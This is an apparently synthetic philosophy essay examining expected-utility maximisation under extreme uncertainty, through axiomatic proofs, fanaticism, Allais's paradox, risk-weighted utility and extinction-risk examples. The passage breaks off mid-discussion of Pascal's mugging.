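# Is expected-utility maximisation the right standard for decisions under extreme uncertainty?

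## The rule and the kinds of uncertainty it must face

Expected-utility maximisation is decision theory's standard rule for choosing under uncertainty. For each option, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products, then chooses an option with the highest total. The idea grew out of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century puzzles about gambling and belief in God, and economists still use it to explain behaviour such as the demand for insurance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it remains the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of suitable means to whatever ends an agent has. The same entry covers four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Several of these can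 arise in a single decision about extreme risks or the far future, where the probabilities may be tiny, the stakes enormous, and the numbers hard to justify.

### Outcomes, prospects and utilities

An outcome is a description of how things turn out in every respect that matters to the choice. A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Utility is a number attached to each outcome, higher for better ones. If option A leads to outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

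EU(A) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered in any weather, which has a utility of 5. Without it, the walker ends up either wet (utility 0) or dry and unencumbered (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities 5, 0 and 10 are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The rule therefore needs the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as a ranking of the outcomes.

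Decision theorists usually infer the gaps between utilities from an agent's preferences among gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. On this reading, the rule requires preferences among gambles to be coherent, in the sense that the agent could be described as maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Preferences that satisfy certain axioms are guaranteed to meet this requirement. Some philosophers instead take utility to measure how good outcomes are, which gives the rule more content and exposes it to more criticism.

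Expected-value maximisation is a stricter rule. It starts from a scale of goodness fixed in advance, such as the number of lives saved, and the agent ranks prospects by their probability-weighted sum on that scale. Saving twice as many lives counts for twice as much, so the agent is risk-neutral. Expected-utility maximisation also allows utility to rise more slowly or more quickly than the number of lives saved. The introductory essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that surely saves one person with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and treats the second as the choice of an expected-utility maximiser, since it saves ten people in expectation. That follows only if utility rises in proportion to lives. If an agent's utility is the square root of the number saved, the sure thing has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble about 0.32, so an expected-utility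 maximiser would choose the sure thing. Utility may even level off towards a ceiling, in which case the utility function is bounded. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, keeps the two rules apart. The distinction matters because many complaints about "expected utility" are really about risk neutrality on an unbounded scale.

### A fund with 3.5 million dollars

Suppose a charitable fund has 3.5 million dollars to spend on one of two options. The safe bet is a public-health programme in poor countries that saves 1,000 lives for certain. The long shot is work that lowers the probability of human extinction this century by one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The safe bet's price of about 3,500 dollars a life is the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate for a vitamin A programme, cited in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026). No real programme offers certainty, but assuming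 it keeps the comparison simple.

If ten billion people live in each century for the next billion years, the future holds 10¹⁷ lives. A shift of 10⁻⁹ is then worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, compared with a thousand for the alternative. The long shot would break even at a shift of 10⁻¹⁴.

One in a billion is an assumption, but it falls within the range of published guesses. Tarsney derives about four expected lives per dollar from cautious inputs, with the same 10¹⁷ lives at stake, which for this budget means a shift in probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Tarsney also cites a more hopeful estimate of one percentage point for 100 billion dollars, which would give the fund a shift of 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. Both estimates depend heavily on judgement.

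The calculation follows a pattern set by Bostrom in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Existential risk, in Bostrom's sense, covers both extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. If a billion people live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, there will be at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, so cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom then allows for minds that run on computers, puts the possible total at 10⁵² lives, gives that figure a 1% chance of being correct, and concludes that a cut of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. Those inputs actually give 10³⁰. The error hardly matters to the argument, but it suggests how easily a difference of ten orders of magnitude can go unnoticed at this scale.

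All these totals assume that a humanity which survives this century will probably survive a great many more. A post on the blog of the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute in Oxford, calculates the value of reducing risk if it won't. If every century has a value v and carries a risk r of catastrophe, then in one version of the model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. Even eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth only v/r, which is five times the value of a single century when r is 20%. With the fund's numbers, v is 10¹⁰ lives and the long shot lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10⁻⁹, which is five billionths of a 20% risk. The long shot is then worth 250 lives, so the safe bet wins under the same rule.

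Tarsney replies that the fund should not rely on a single model. If it gives the billion-year future even one chance in 100,000, that possibility alone adds 1,000 expected lives, and the long shot again has the higher expected value. Tarsney thinks it overconfident to assign a probability below about one in a thousand to the idea that risk is unusually high now and will later fall. That may be so, but this reply preserves the astronomical stakes by relying on another small probability, and the dispute is about how much weight small probabilities deserve.

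In the example, humanity has a substantial chance of surviving with or without the money, which only slightly changes that chance. The long shot is therefore unlike a lottery ticket that wins once in a billion draws and otherwise leaves humanity extinct. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, distinguishes tiny probabilities from tiny differences in probability. Voting is an everyday example of the latter, since a candidate can win without any one particular vote. Tarsney argues that real decisions nearly always involve tiny differences in probability, and that an agent ought to care about how well things turn out rather than about the difference the agent personally makes.

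This changes the answer when the utility function is curved. Suppose the fund takes the square root of the lives its own money saves. The safe bet scores about 32 and the long shot about 0.32. Suppose instead that it takes the square root of all the human lives in history, roughly 10¹¹ so far and 10¹⁷ more if humanity survives. An extra 1,000 lives now adds at most 0.0016 to utility, even if extinction is otherwise certain, while the long shot still adds about 0.32, so the long shot wins by two hundred to one. A fund that dislikes long shots therefore can't rely on a curved utility function alone to rule them out.

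### Four conditions of uncertainty

In the mildest case, the odds are known. A casino knows the odds at its roulette table, and an insurer with long records comes close. Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that some writers reserve the word "risk" for this case, use "uncertainty" where an agent can only judge probabilities subjectively, and use "ignorance" where the agent cannot do even that. When the odds are known, the rule has every input it needs, and the remaining dispute is whether people may dislike risk in ways that no utility function captures.

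Tiny probabilities of vast stakes raise a different worry. Even when the probabilities and utilities are known exactly, the product of a minute probability and an enormous utility can outweigh everything else in the sum. A lottery with known odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰ and a large enough prize would be just as troubling, so the doubt is about whether the rule is right to weigh outcomes this way.

In other cases, the evidence does not justify any single probability. Bostrom treats the probability of an existential risk as the degree of confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence. In that sense, an empty cave is unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. This gives the rule a probability to use, but it assumes that an ideally reasonable observer would settle on one figure. Bostrom also points out that an analysis may itself be wrong.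 Suppose engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but their analysis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance if it does. The overall probability is then about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, for which nobody has done a calculation. Very small probabilities therefore tend to be unjustified too. Some theorists respond by representing belief with a set of probability functions instead of one.

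The rule has most difficulty with unawareness, the philosophers' term for not having thought of some possible outcomes. Its formula sums over a list of outcomes, so it gives no weight to any that are missing. The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished a "grand world" problem, which specifies everything that might matter to the agent, from the simplified "small world" problems that people actually solve. Thoma reports a test proposed by the philosopher James Joyce, under which an agent may rely on the simplified problem to the extent that the agent has reason to believe the full one would give the same answer. The walker with the umbrella can easily meet this test, but it is hard to see what reason a fund would have when its spending may have effects over a billion years.

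The fund faces at least the last three at once. Its stakes are vast and its probability shift is tiny, the figure of 10⁻⁹ has little support, and no one can list everything that might happen over the next billion years. An argument that resolves one of these difficulties may not resolve the others.

### Fanaticism, anti-fanaticism and stochastic dominance

Philosophers use "fanaticism" as a neutral technical term. Wilkinson defines it as the thesis that, for any probability above zero and any finite good, some finite prize is so large that a gamble with that probability of the prize, and nothing otherwise, is better than the good for certain. If the sure good is 1,000 lives and the probability is one in a googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰), an expected-value maximiser prefers the gamble for any prize above 10¹⁰³ lives. Tarsney states the thesis as a requirement on rational preference and adds a counterpart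 for losses, in which a fanatic accepts a bad outcome for certain to avoid a tiny risk of a sufficiently terrible one.

Anti-fanaticism is the contrary requirement that, for at least some sure good and some tiny probability, the agent must keep the sure good however large the prize. An anti-fanatic might refuse to give up the 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-googol chance of any future, however good. Most people sympathise with anti-fanaticism, and one of Tarsney's cases illustrates its appeal. In it, the agent can trade hundreds of millions of years of guaranteed prosperity and justice for a one-in-a-googol chance of something better still, with immediate annihilation otherwise. Rationality might require neither attitude, so an argument that refutes fanaticism does not establish anti-fanaticism.

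If value has no upper limit, expected-value maximisation implies fanaticism. Expected-utility maximisation does not, because the utility function can be bounded, which limits how much any prize can add. The fund's choice does not settle the question of fanaticism either. An opponent of fanaticism can accept the long shot at a probability of 10⁻⁹ but refuse a similar offer at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a fanatic whose utility function is concave may refuse 10¹⁷ lives as too small a prize.

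Stochastic dominance is a much weaker principle, and people on all sides of the debate tend to accept it. Prospect A dominates prospect B if A is at least as likely as B to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, A saves one life or three with equal chances, and B saves one life or two with equal chances. Both are certain to save at least one and have an even chance of saving at least two, but only A can save three, so A is better. The comparison requires only a ranking of outcomes and their probabilities, not a utility function. Stochastic dominance does not settle the fund's choice if one counts only the lives the money saves, because the safe bet is far more likely to save at least 1,000, while only the long shot has any chance of saving 10¹⁷.

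### Standards, procedures and tests

Expected-utility maximisation can serve as a standard for what makes a choice rational or as a procedure for making the choice. Thoma observes that it could be a good standard and a bad procedure, if most people estimate badly and do better with simple heuristics. Bostrom proposes "maxipok" as a rule of thumb, without claiming that it is always valid: maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without existential catastrophe. The fund's trustees might likewise decide to back only programmes with measured results, and a firm believer in expected utility could approve. The objection that nobody can do the calculations therefore counts against the procedure. It counts against the standard only if there is no right answer for the calculations to approximate, which is the real threat when probabilities lack justification or some possible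 outcomes have not been identified.

No observation can directly refute a standard of this kind. People often choose in ways that expected utility theory fails to predict, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that does not settle how they should choose. Critics and defenders can instead identify the drawbacks of accepting the rule and of giving it up.

Proofs establish which attractive principles commit an agent to the rule, and which cannot all be true together. Thought experiments compare the rule's verdicts with intuition, which is sometimes unreliable. Wilkinson cites evidence that jurors convict as readily on fingerprints with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on fingerprints with a rate of one in a million. Sequences of choices can expose self-defeating preferences. For example, someone who would swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to get A back ends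 up with what they started with, but less money. Calculations show what rival rules recommend given realistic numbers, and forecasting records indicate whether anyone can supply such numbers. Experiments on people help to separate stable intuitions from effects of wording. Models of other agents cover cases where the uncertainty is about somebody else's choice. Applied work on climate and long-term planning tests whether the rule gives any usable advice.

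## Proofs from axioms

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility. None of the conditions mentions utility, and each appears to require less than the rule does. Anyone who rejects the rule therefore has to say which condition is wrong.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

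Write A ⪯ B when the agent likes B at least as much as A, A ≺ B when the agent strictly prefers B, and A ~ B when the agent is indifferent. Let pA + (1 − p)B stand for a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. The four axioms are:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A. The agent can compare every pair of options.
- Transitivity: if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C.
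- Continuity: if A ⪯ B ⪯ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some probability p. Some mixture of the worse and the better option is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ⪯ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ⪯ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their order as it was.

The theorem also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. When there are finitely many outcomes, with b the best and w the worst, the proof has four steps.

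1. Calibrate. By continuity, for each outcome o there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between o for certain and a lottery that gives b with that probability and w otherwise. Call this probability u(o). Then u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0.
2. Substitute. Take a lottery that gives outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. By independence, swapping each outcome for its calibrated lottery makes the whole neither better nor worse.
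3. Reduce. The only final prizes are now b and w, and the overall probability of b is p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ). That sum is the expected utility of the original lottery.
4. Compare. If two lotteries over b and w differ in their chance of b, they match except for a slice of probability in which one gives b and the other w. By independence, that slice decides the matter, so the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

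The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The traveller must therefore value an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff exactly as much as a 7/8 chance of Cardiff and a 1/8 chance of Amsterdam. The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to every utility, gives another function that represents the same preferences.

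Philosophers have questioned all four axioms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson question whether an agent must be able to compare making two more people literate with helping two more people to reach the age of sixty. A common response is that preferences may have gaps, provided the agent could fill them without breaking the other axioms. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, which a later section examines. Many people say they would accept no chance of dying for ten dollars, which seems to violate continuity, but the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and crossing carries a small risk of death. Continuity is also weaker than fanaticism, because it requires only a small enough probability for fixed outcomes, whereas fanaticism requires a large enough prize for a fixed probability.

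### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, which is more reasonable for roulette than for the next billion years. In 1954, Savage removed that assumption by deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes two earlier results, one that derived probabilities from coherent bets for money and another that derived utilities from given probabilities.

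Savage's agent chooses among acts without knowing which state of the world is actual. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads more likely, and Savage used such preferences between bets to define comparative belief.

The best-known axiom goes by the name of the sure-thing principle. Consider four acts whose outcomes depend on whether an event E happens:

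| Act | If E | If not E |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

An agent who likes g at least as much as f must like g′ at least as much as f′. When E fails, f and g have the same outcomes as each other, and so do f′ and g′, so what happens in that case should make no difference. Savage's example was a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican candidate were going to win an election, and also if the Democrat were, and so should buy it without waiting for the result. Baccelli and Hartmann point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used the name "sure-thing principle" for this informal idea, which motivates both the axiom in the table and a second axiom, that an outcome is equally desirable in whichever state it occurs.

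The remaining axioms require the agent to have complete and transitive preferences, to prefer at least one option to another, and to rank bets the same way whatever the size of the prize. The agent must also be able to divide states ever more finely, for example by imagining more tosses of a coin. An agent who satisfies all the axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The last stage of the proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

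Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including some that make no sense. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome should be described as "lemonade in hot weather". The agent must then have preferences about an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when the day is cold. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later built a theory without such acts, but it requires an axiom of its own, which he defended by saying, "The axiom is there because we need it".

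### Small worlds

Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside small worlds. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, recalls that Savage explained this limit with two proverbs: in a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world you can cross some bridges only when you come to them.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that the axioms require consistency, but consistent beliefs can be wildly inaccurate. Physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each predicts well in its own domain. On Binmore's reading, Savage valued consistency because of the work it takes to reach it. An agent starts with gut feelings, imagines every course that events might take, and asks what it would be reasonable to believe after each. The answers conflict,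 and the agent revises them until they are consistent. The revised answers can then all be derived from a single starting set of probabilities (a prior) by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Applying the rule therefore only keeps track of judgements the agent has already made.

Binmore complains that modern Bayesians work backwards, starting with a prior and deducing everything else from it. They then have to explain where the prior comes from. One common answer is to give states equal probability when the agent has no reason to think one more likely than another. But this makes the odd assumption that the agent has a complete list of the possible states and yet no idea how likely any of them is.

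In a large world, the agent can never finish revising. An unforeseen event may change the list of states, and Binmore sees no reason why the agent's old probabilities should then keep their old proportions. Nobody blames Newton, for example, for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add up. Binmore compares a Bayesian who ignores these problems to someone who applies Euclid's geometry to the whole Earth. The angles of a triangle in a field add up to about 180 degrees, but those of a triangle drawn across an ocean add up to more.

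Binmore accepts Bayesian methods in game theory, and in statistics where similar priors have worked well before. A defender of expected utility might reply that the theorem describes an ideal agent who has already thought of everything, and that real people should come as close as they can. This defends the standard but gives little help to the charitable fund with its billion-year calculation. If one board of trustees thought its grant lowered the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁹ and another thought 10⁻²⁰, they would make opposite choices, even though both could satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

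### Risk-neutrality and Harsanyi's theorem

Agreement on the probabilities would not settle the matter either. In the proof, an outcome's utility is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and gambling on the best outcome at the risk of the worst. Utility therefore reflects the agent's existing attitude to gambling. Suppose the fund counts only the lives its own money saves, from none at worst to 10¹⁷ at best. If it would accept a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of the best outcome in place of 1,000 lives for certain, it is risk-neutral and takes the long shot at 10⁻⁹. If it would insist on a one-in-a-million chance, then 1,000 lives have a utility of 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the long shot's expected utility of 10⁻⁹, and the fund takes the safe bet. Both attitudes are compatible with all four axioms. The axioms also leave open whether utility has an upper limit,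 although prospects with infinitely many outcomes give some reason for one.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to supply what is missing. Take a fixed group of n people. Suppose that what is good for each person under uncertainty satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that person i has a utility function uᵢ, and that a planner's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms too. Now add a principle that economists call ex ante Pareto: if a prospect is better for everyone, in terms of each person's own expected utility, then it is better overall, and if it is equally good for everyone, it is equally good overall. The planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

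U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The Pareto principle implies that the planner's valuation depends only on individuals' expected utilities. When two prospects are combined in a lottery, each person's expected utility for the lottery is the probability-weighted average of their expected utilities for the two prospects, and the same is true of the planner's. The planner's valuation must therefore be a linear function of individuals' expected utilities, with equal weight on each person if the planner is impartial.

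Suppose that 1,000 people are in danger, and that each has a utility of 1 if rescued and 0 if not. U is then the number of people rescued, and the planner must be risk-neutral about lives. Suppose instead that the planner maximises the expected square root of the number rescued. Option A is certain to rescue one person, picked at random, while option B has a 1 in 500 chance of rescuing all 1,000. The planner scores A at 1 and B at about 0.06, and so chooses A. But each person's chance of rescue is 0.1% under A and 0.2% under B, so the planner has chosen the option that gives all 1,000 people worse prospects.

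The best-known reply, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that each uᵢ in the theorem is derived from preferences among gambles, so it need not measure how well a person's life goes. The sum of these numbers therefore need not measure total welfare. This matters much more when lives differ in quality than when the only question is who lives and who dies.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, which is a bigger problem for the fund because nearly all of the 10¹⁷ people will exist only if humanity survives. Discussing a rival to expected utility, Mogensen (2024) observes in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that it makes no sense to ask what a gamble is worth to people who exist in only some of its outcomes. The same difficulty affects Harsanyi's theorem, because its Pareto principle depends on what gambles are worth to each person. The theorem makes a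 strong case for risk-neutrality in rescuing people who already exist, but extending it to the long shot requires further assumptions about how existence compares with never existing.

### Allais's choices

Independence does much of the work in these proofs, and the French economist Maurice Allais attacked it in 1953 with a pair of choices. In the version that Mogensen gives, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

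| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Many people prefer B to A, and also prefer C to D. No utility function allows both. Preferring B to A means that

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring C to D means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), and so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

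The second result contradicts the first. The gambles in each pair differ only in the last two columns, where A is identical to C and B to D. By independence, the first column should not affect the choice within either pair.

People who choose B and C can explain their choices quite well. Gamble A carries a risk of getting nothing when they could have had a million for certain. In the second choice, they will probably get nothing either way, so a slightly greater risk of that is worth accepting for a chance at five million. Certainty is a property of a whole gamble, so comparing the gambles one column at a time misses it.

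Savage first chose as Allais predicted and then, according to Binmore, revised his answers until they were consistent. Other defenders of the rule redescribe the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than simply getting nothing, and if these are different outcomes with different utilities, the choices no longer contradict the rule. But Savage's theorem then needs acts in which someone regrets turning down a sure million that was never on offer. Redescription also needs limits, because an agent who is always allowed to call the outcomes different can never violate independence. Allais's choices show that independence forbids something many people find reasonable on reflection, but they do not refute the axiom, since the intuition behind them could be a mistake.

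### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed the fullest theory that permits these choices. List the possible outcomes of a prospect from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(p) = p², the agent is averse to risk in a way that does not depend on the shape of the utility function.

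In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally and must choose between two reserves. One offers 49 new species for certain, and the other offers an even chance of 100 or none. If utility measures enjoyment, expected utility favours the second reserve, by 50 to 49. Going to the first seems perfectly sensible, and Buchak's rule allows it, since with r(p) = p² the second reserve is worth only 0.25 × 100 = 25.

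The rule also allows Allais's choices. If utility is the square root of the prize in millions and r(p) = p², B scores 1 and A scores 0.992, while C scores 0.022 and D scores 0.012.

The rule's implications for the fund depend on which lives the fund counts. Let utility be proportional to lives, and keep r(p) = p². If only the lives saved by the fund's own money matter, the long shot's probability of 10⁻⁹ has a weight of 10⁻¹⁸, and the long shot is worth a tenth of a life. But suppose the fund cares about everyone who will ever live, and humanity has a 0.8 chance of surviving. Raising that chance to 0.81 raises r from 0.64 to 0.656, which is 1.6 times the rise in probability, and the factor is the same for a much smaller rise. The long shot is then worth 1.6 × 10⁸ lives, compared with 1,000 for the safe bet. This is because extinction is the worst outcome here, and an agent who is especially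 worried about the worst outcome puts extra value on making it less likely. The rule would favour the safe bet only if humanity's chance of survival were below about five in a million.

The rule also does not avoid fanaticism. Wilkinson notes in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that if utility is unbounded and r is continuous and always increasing, a tiny chance of a large enough prize will still outweigh any sure good. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-googol chance has a weight of only 10⁻²⁰⁰, but a prize of more than 10²⁰³ lives makes up for it.

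### Risk aversion and human extinction

Extinction need not be the worst outcome. Pettigrew considers a future in which ten billion people at a time live in misery for a billion years, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew sums up the resulting argument that extinction is the less risky option because a long future could hold vast happiness or vast suffering. The model has four possible futures. One unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column shows the weight that a moderately risk-averse agent with r(p) = p^1.5 gives each future. This agent values an even chance of 100 units or nothing at about 35 units.

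| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | about 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A donor can give to a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or to a Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three outcomes grow or shrink in proportion. By expected utility, the first charity does about a billion units of good. By risk-weighted expected utility, it does about nine million units of harm, and the second charity does about that much good. The ranking reverses because the happy future, though a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, gets only about a fifth of the weight (last column of the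 table).

Pettigrew then extends the conclusion to donors who don't mind risk. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch, and knows that three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. On this view, even a risk-neutral donor should choose cautiously on behalf of future people, since most people are averse to risk and future people probably will be too. Buchak's *Weighing the risks of climate change* defends giving similar priority to the worse possible consequences of climate policy. But Pettigrew does not recommend giving to the Quiet End Foundation, and is undecided whether the fault lies in the decision theory, the ethics or somewhere else.

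The result holds whatever the probability of extinction, and despite large changes in how much the donation achieves. But if art, science and other goods beyond pleasure make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable, the moderately risk-averse agent switches back to the Happy Future Fund. The probability of the happy future matters even more. Raising humanity's chance of survival raises the probabilities of the happy and miserable futures in proportion, so with r(p) = p^1.5 it does good whenever the happy future's probability, raised to the power 1.5, exceeds the miserable one's. If the happy future remains a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, as Pettigrew assumes, its probability need only be above about one in 10,000. With r(p) = p² the threshold is about 1%. A fairly cautious donor who keeps that ratio and thinks humanity has even a one-in-ten chance of flourishing for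 a billion years should therefore still work to prevent extinction.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that the donor has better options than hastening extinction. To make a miserable future less likely, the donor can work directly against permanent totalitarianism or war. Whatever the donor's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from misery to good futures than to extinction. Hastening extinction would also probably require violence, which could make a miserable future more likely. The objection is persuasive as practical advice, but it does not challenge Buchak's rule.

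They also reject the inference from the climbers. The leader may have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. That would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without asking about the patient's attitude to risk. A choice that determines who will exist may also determine their attitudes to risk. In one of their cases, a parent can have a cautious child with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different, bolder child whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The cautious child's attitude favours having the bold child and vice versa, so whichever child the parent has, the other choice would have been right by that child's attitude.

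Mogensen's objection returns to Allais's gambles. Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, both prefer B to A and C to D. One policy gives Afryea gamble B and Beom-seok gamble C, and the other gives Afryea A and Beom-seok D, so both people prefer the first policy. Yet whichever ticket comes up, the two policies give the same pair of prizes and differ at most in who gets which. On ticket 95, for instance, one person gets five million and the other gets one million under either policy. Pettigrew's argument requires a planner who cares impartially about outcomes and also respects both people's attitudes to risk, but such a planner would have to be indifferent between the policies and also choose the first.

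Pettigrew had anticipated a related objection and replied that any plausible theory that adds up people's utilities will sometimes override a unanimous preference, because people differ in their attitudes to risk. That is true, but Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitude to risk. If both maximised expected utility with the same utility function, the conflict could not arise. This gives independence some support that Allais's own examples do not undermine, at least as a condition on what is good for people. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude similarly from a nearly identical case that a person may rationally have Allais's preferences, but that those preferences probably do not reveal what is in the person's interest.

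Their last case tests Buchak's rule itself. Two planets face the same gamble, a 30% chance that both become dystopias and a 70% chance that both become utopias. A utopia counts as 100, a dystopia as −100 and an extinct planet as 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble for a single planet is worth −2, so a risk-averse humanity would rather be extinct. It can end itself now, or wait and end itself later, with an even chance of developing the means to make the other planet extinct too. The rule scores ending now at −2 and waiting at −15.5, even though waiting looks like the obvious choice for anyone who thinks the gamble too dangerous. Waiting scores lower because the chance to make the other planet extinct adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is reason enough to abandon the rule.

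## Thought experiments: Pascal's mugging and the St Petersburg game

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that prudence favours belief in God. If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness, which is worth infinitely more than anything they give up, so even a small probability that God exists gives belief an infinite expected utility. One reply is that other possible gods might reward the opposite conduct. Another is that the argument equally supports tossing a coin to decide whether to believe, since half of an infinite expected utility is still infinite. Pascal's mugging raises a similar problem with finite stakes.

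### A short name for a vast number

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow stands for raising to a power, and each extra arrow stands for repeating the operation before it:

- 3↑3 = 3³ = 27
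- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high
- 3↑↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3)

Pascal's mugging combines expected utility with Solomonoff induction, a well-known way of choosing prior probabilities. Solomonoff induction formalises Ockham's razor by favouring hypotheses that a short computer program can describe. Each extra bit of program halves the probability, so 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. The penalty does not depend on the program's running time or memory use, so a hypothesis about an enormous world may be penalised only slightly more than one about a small world.

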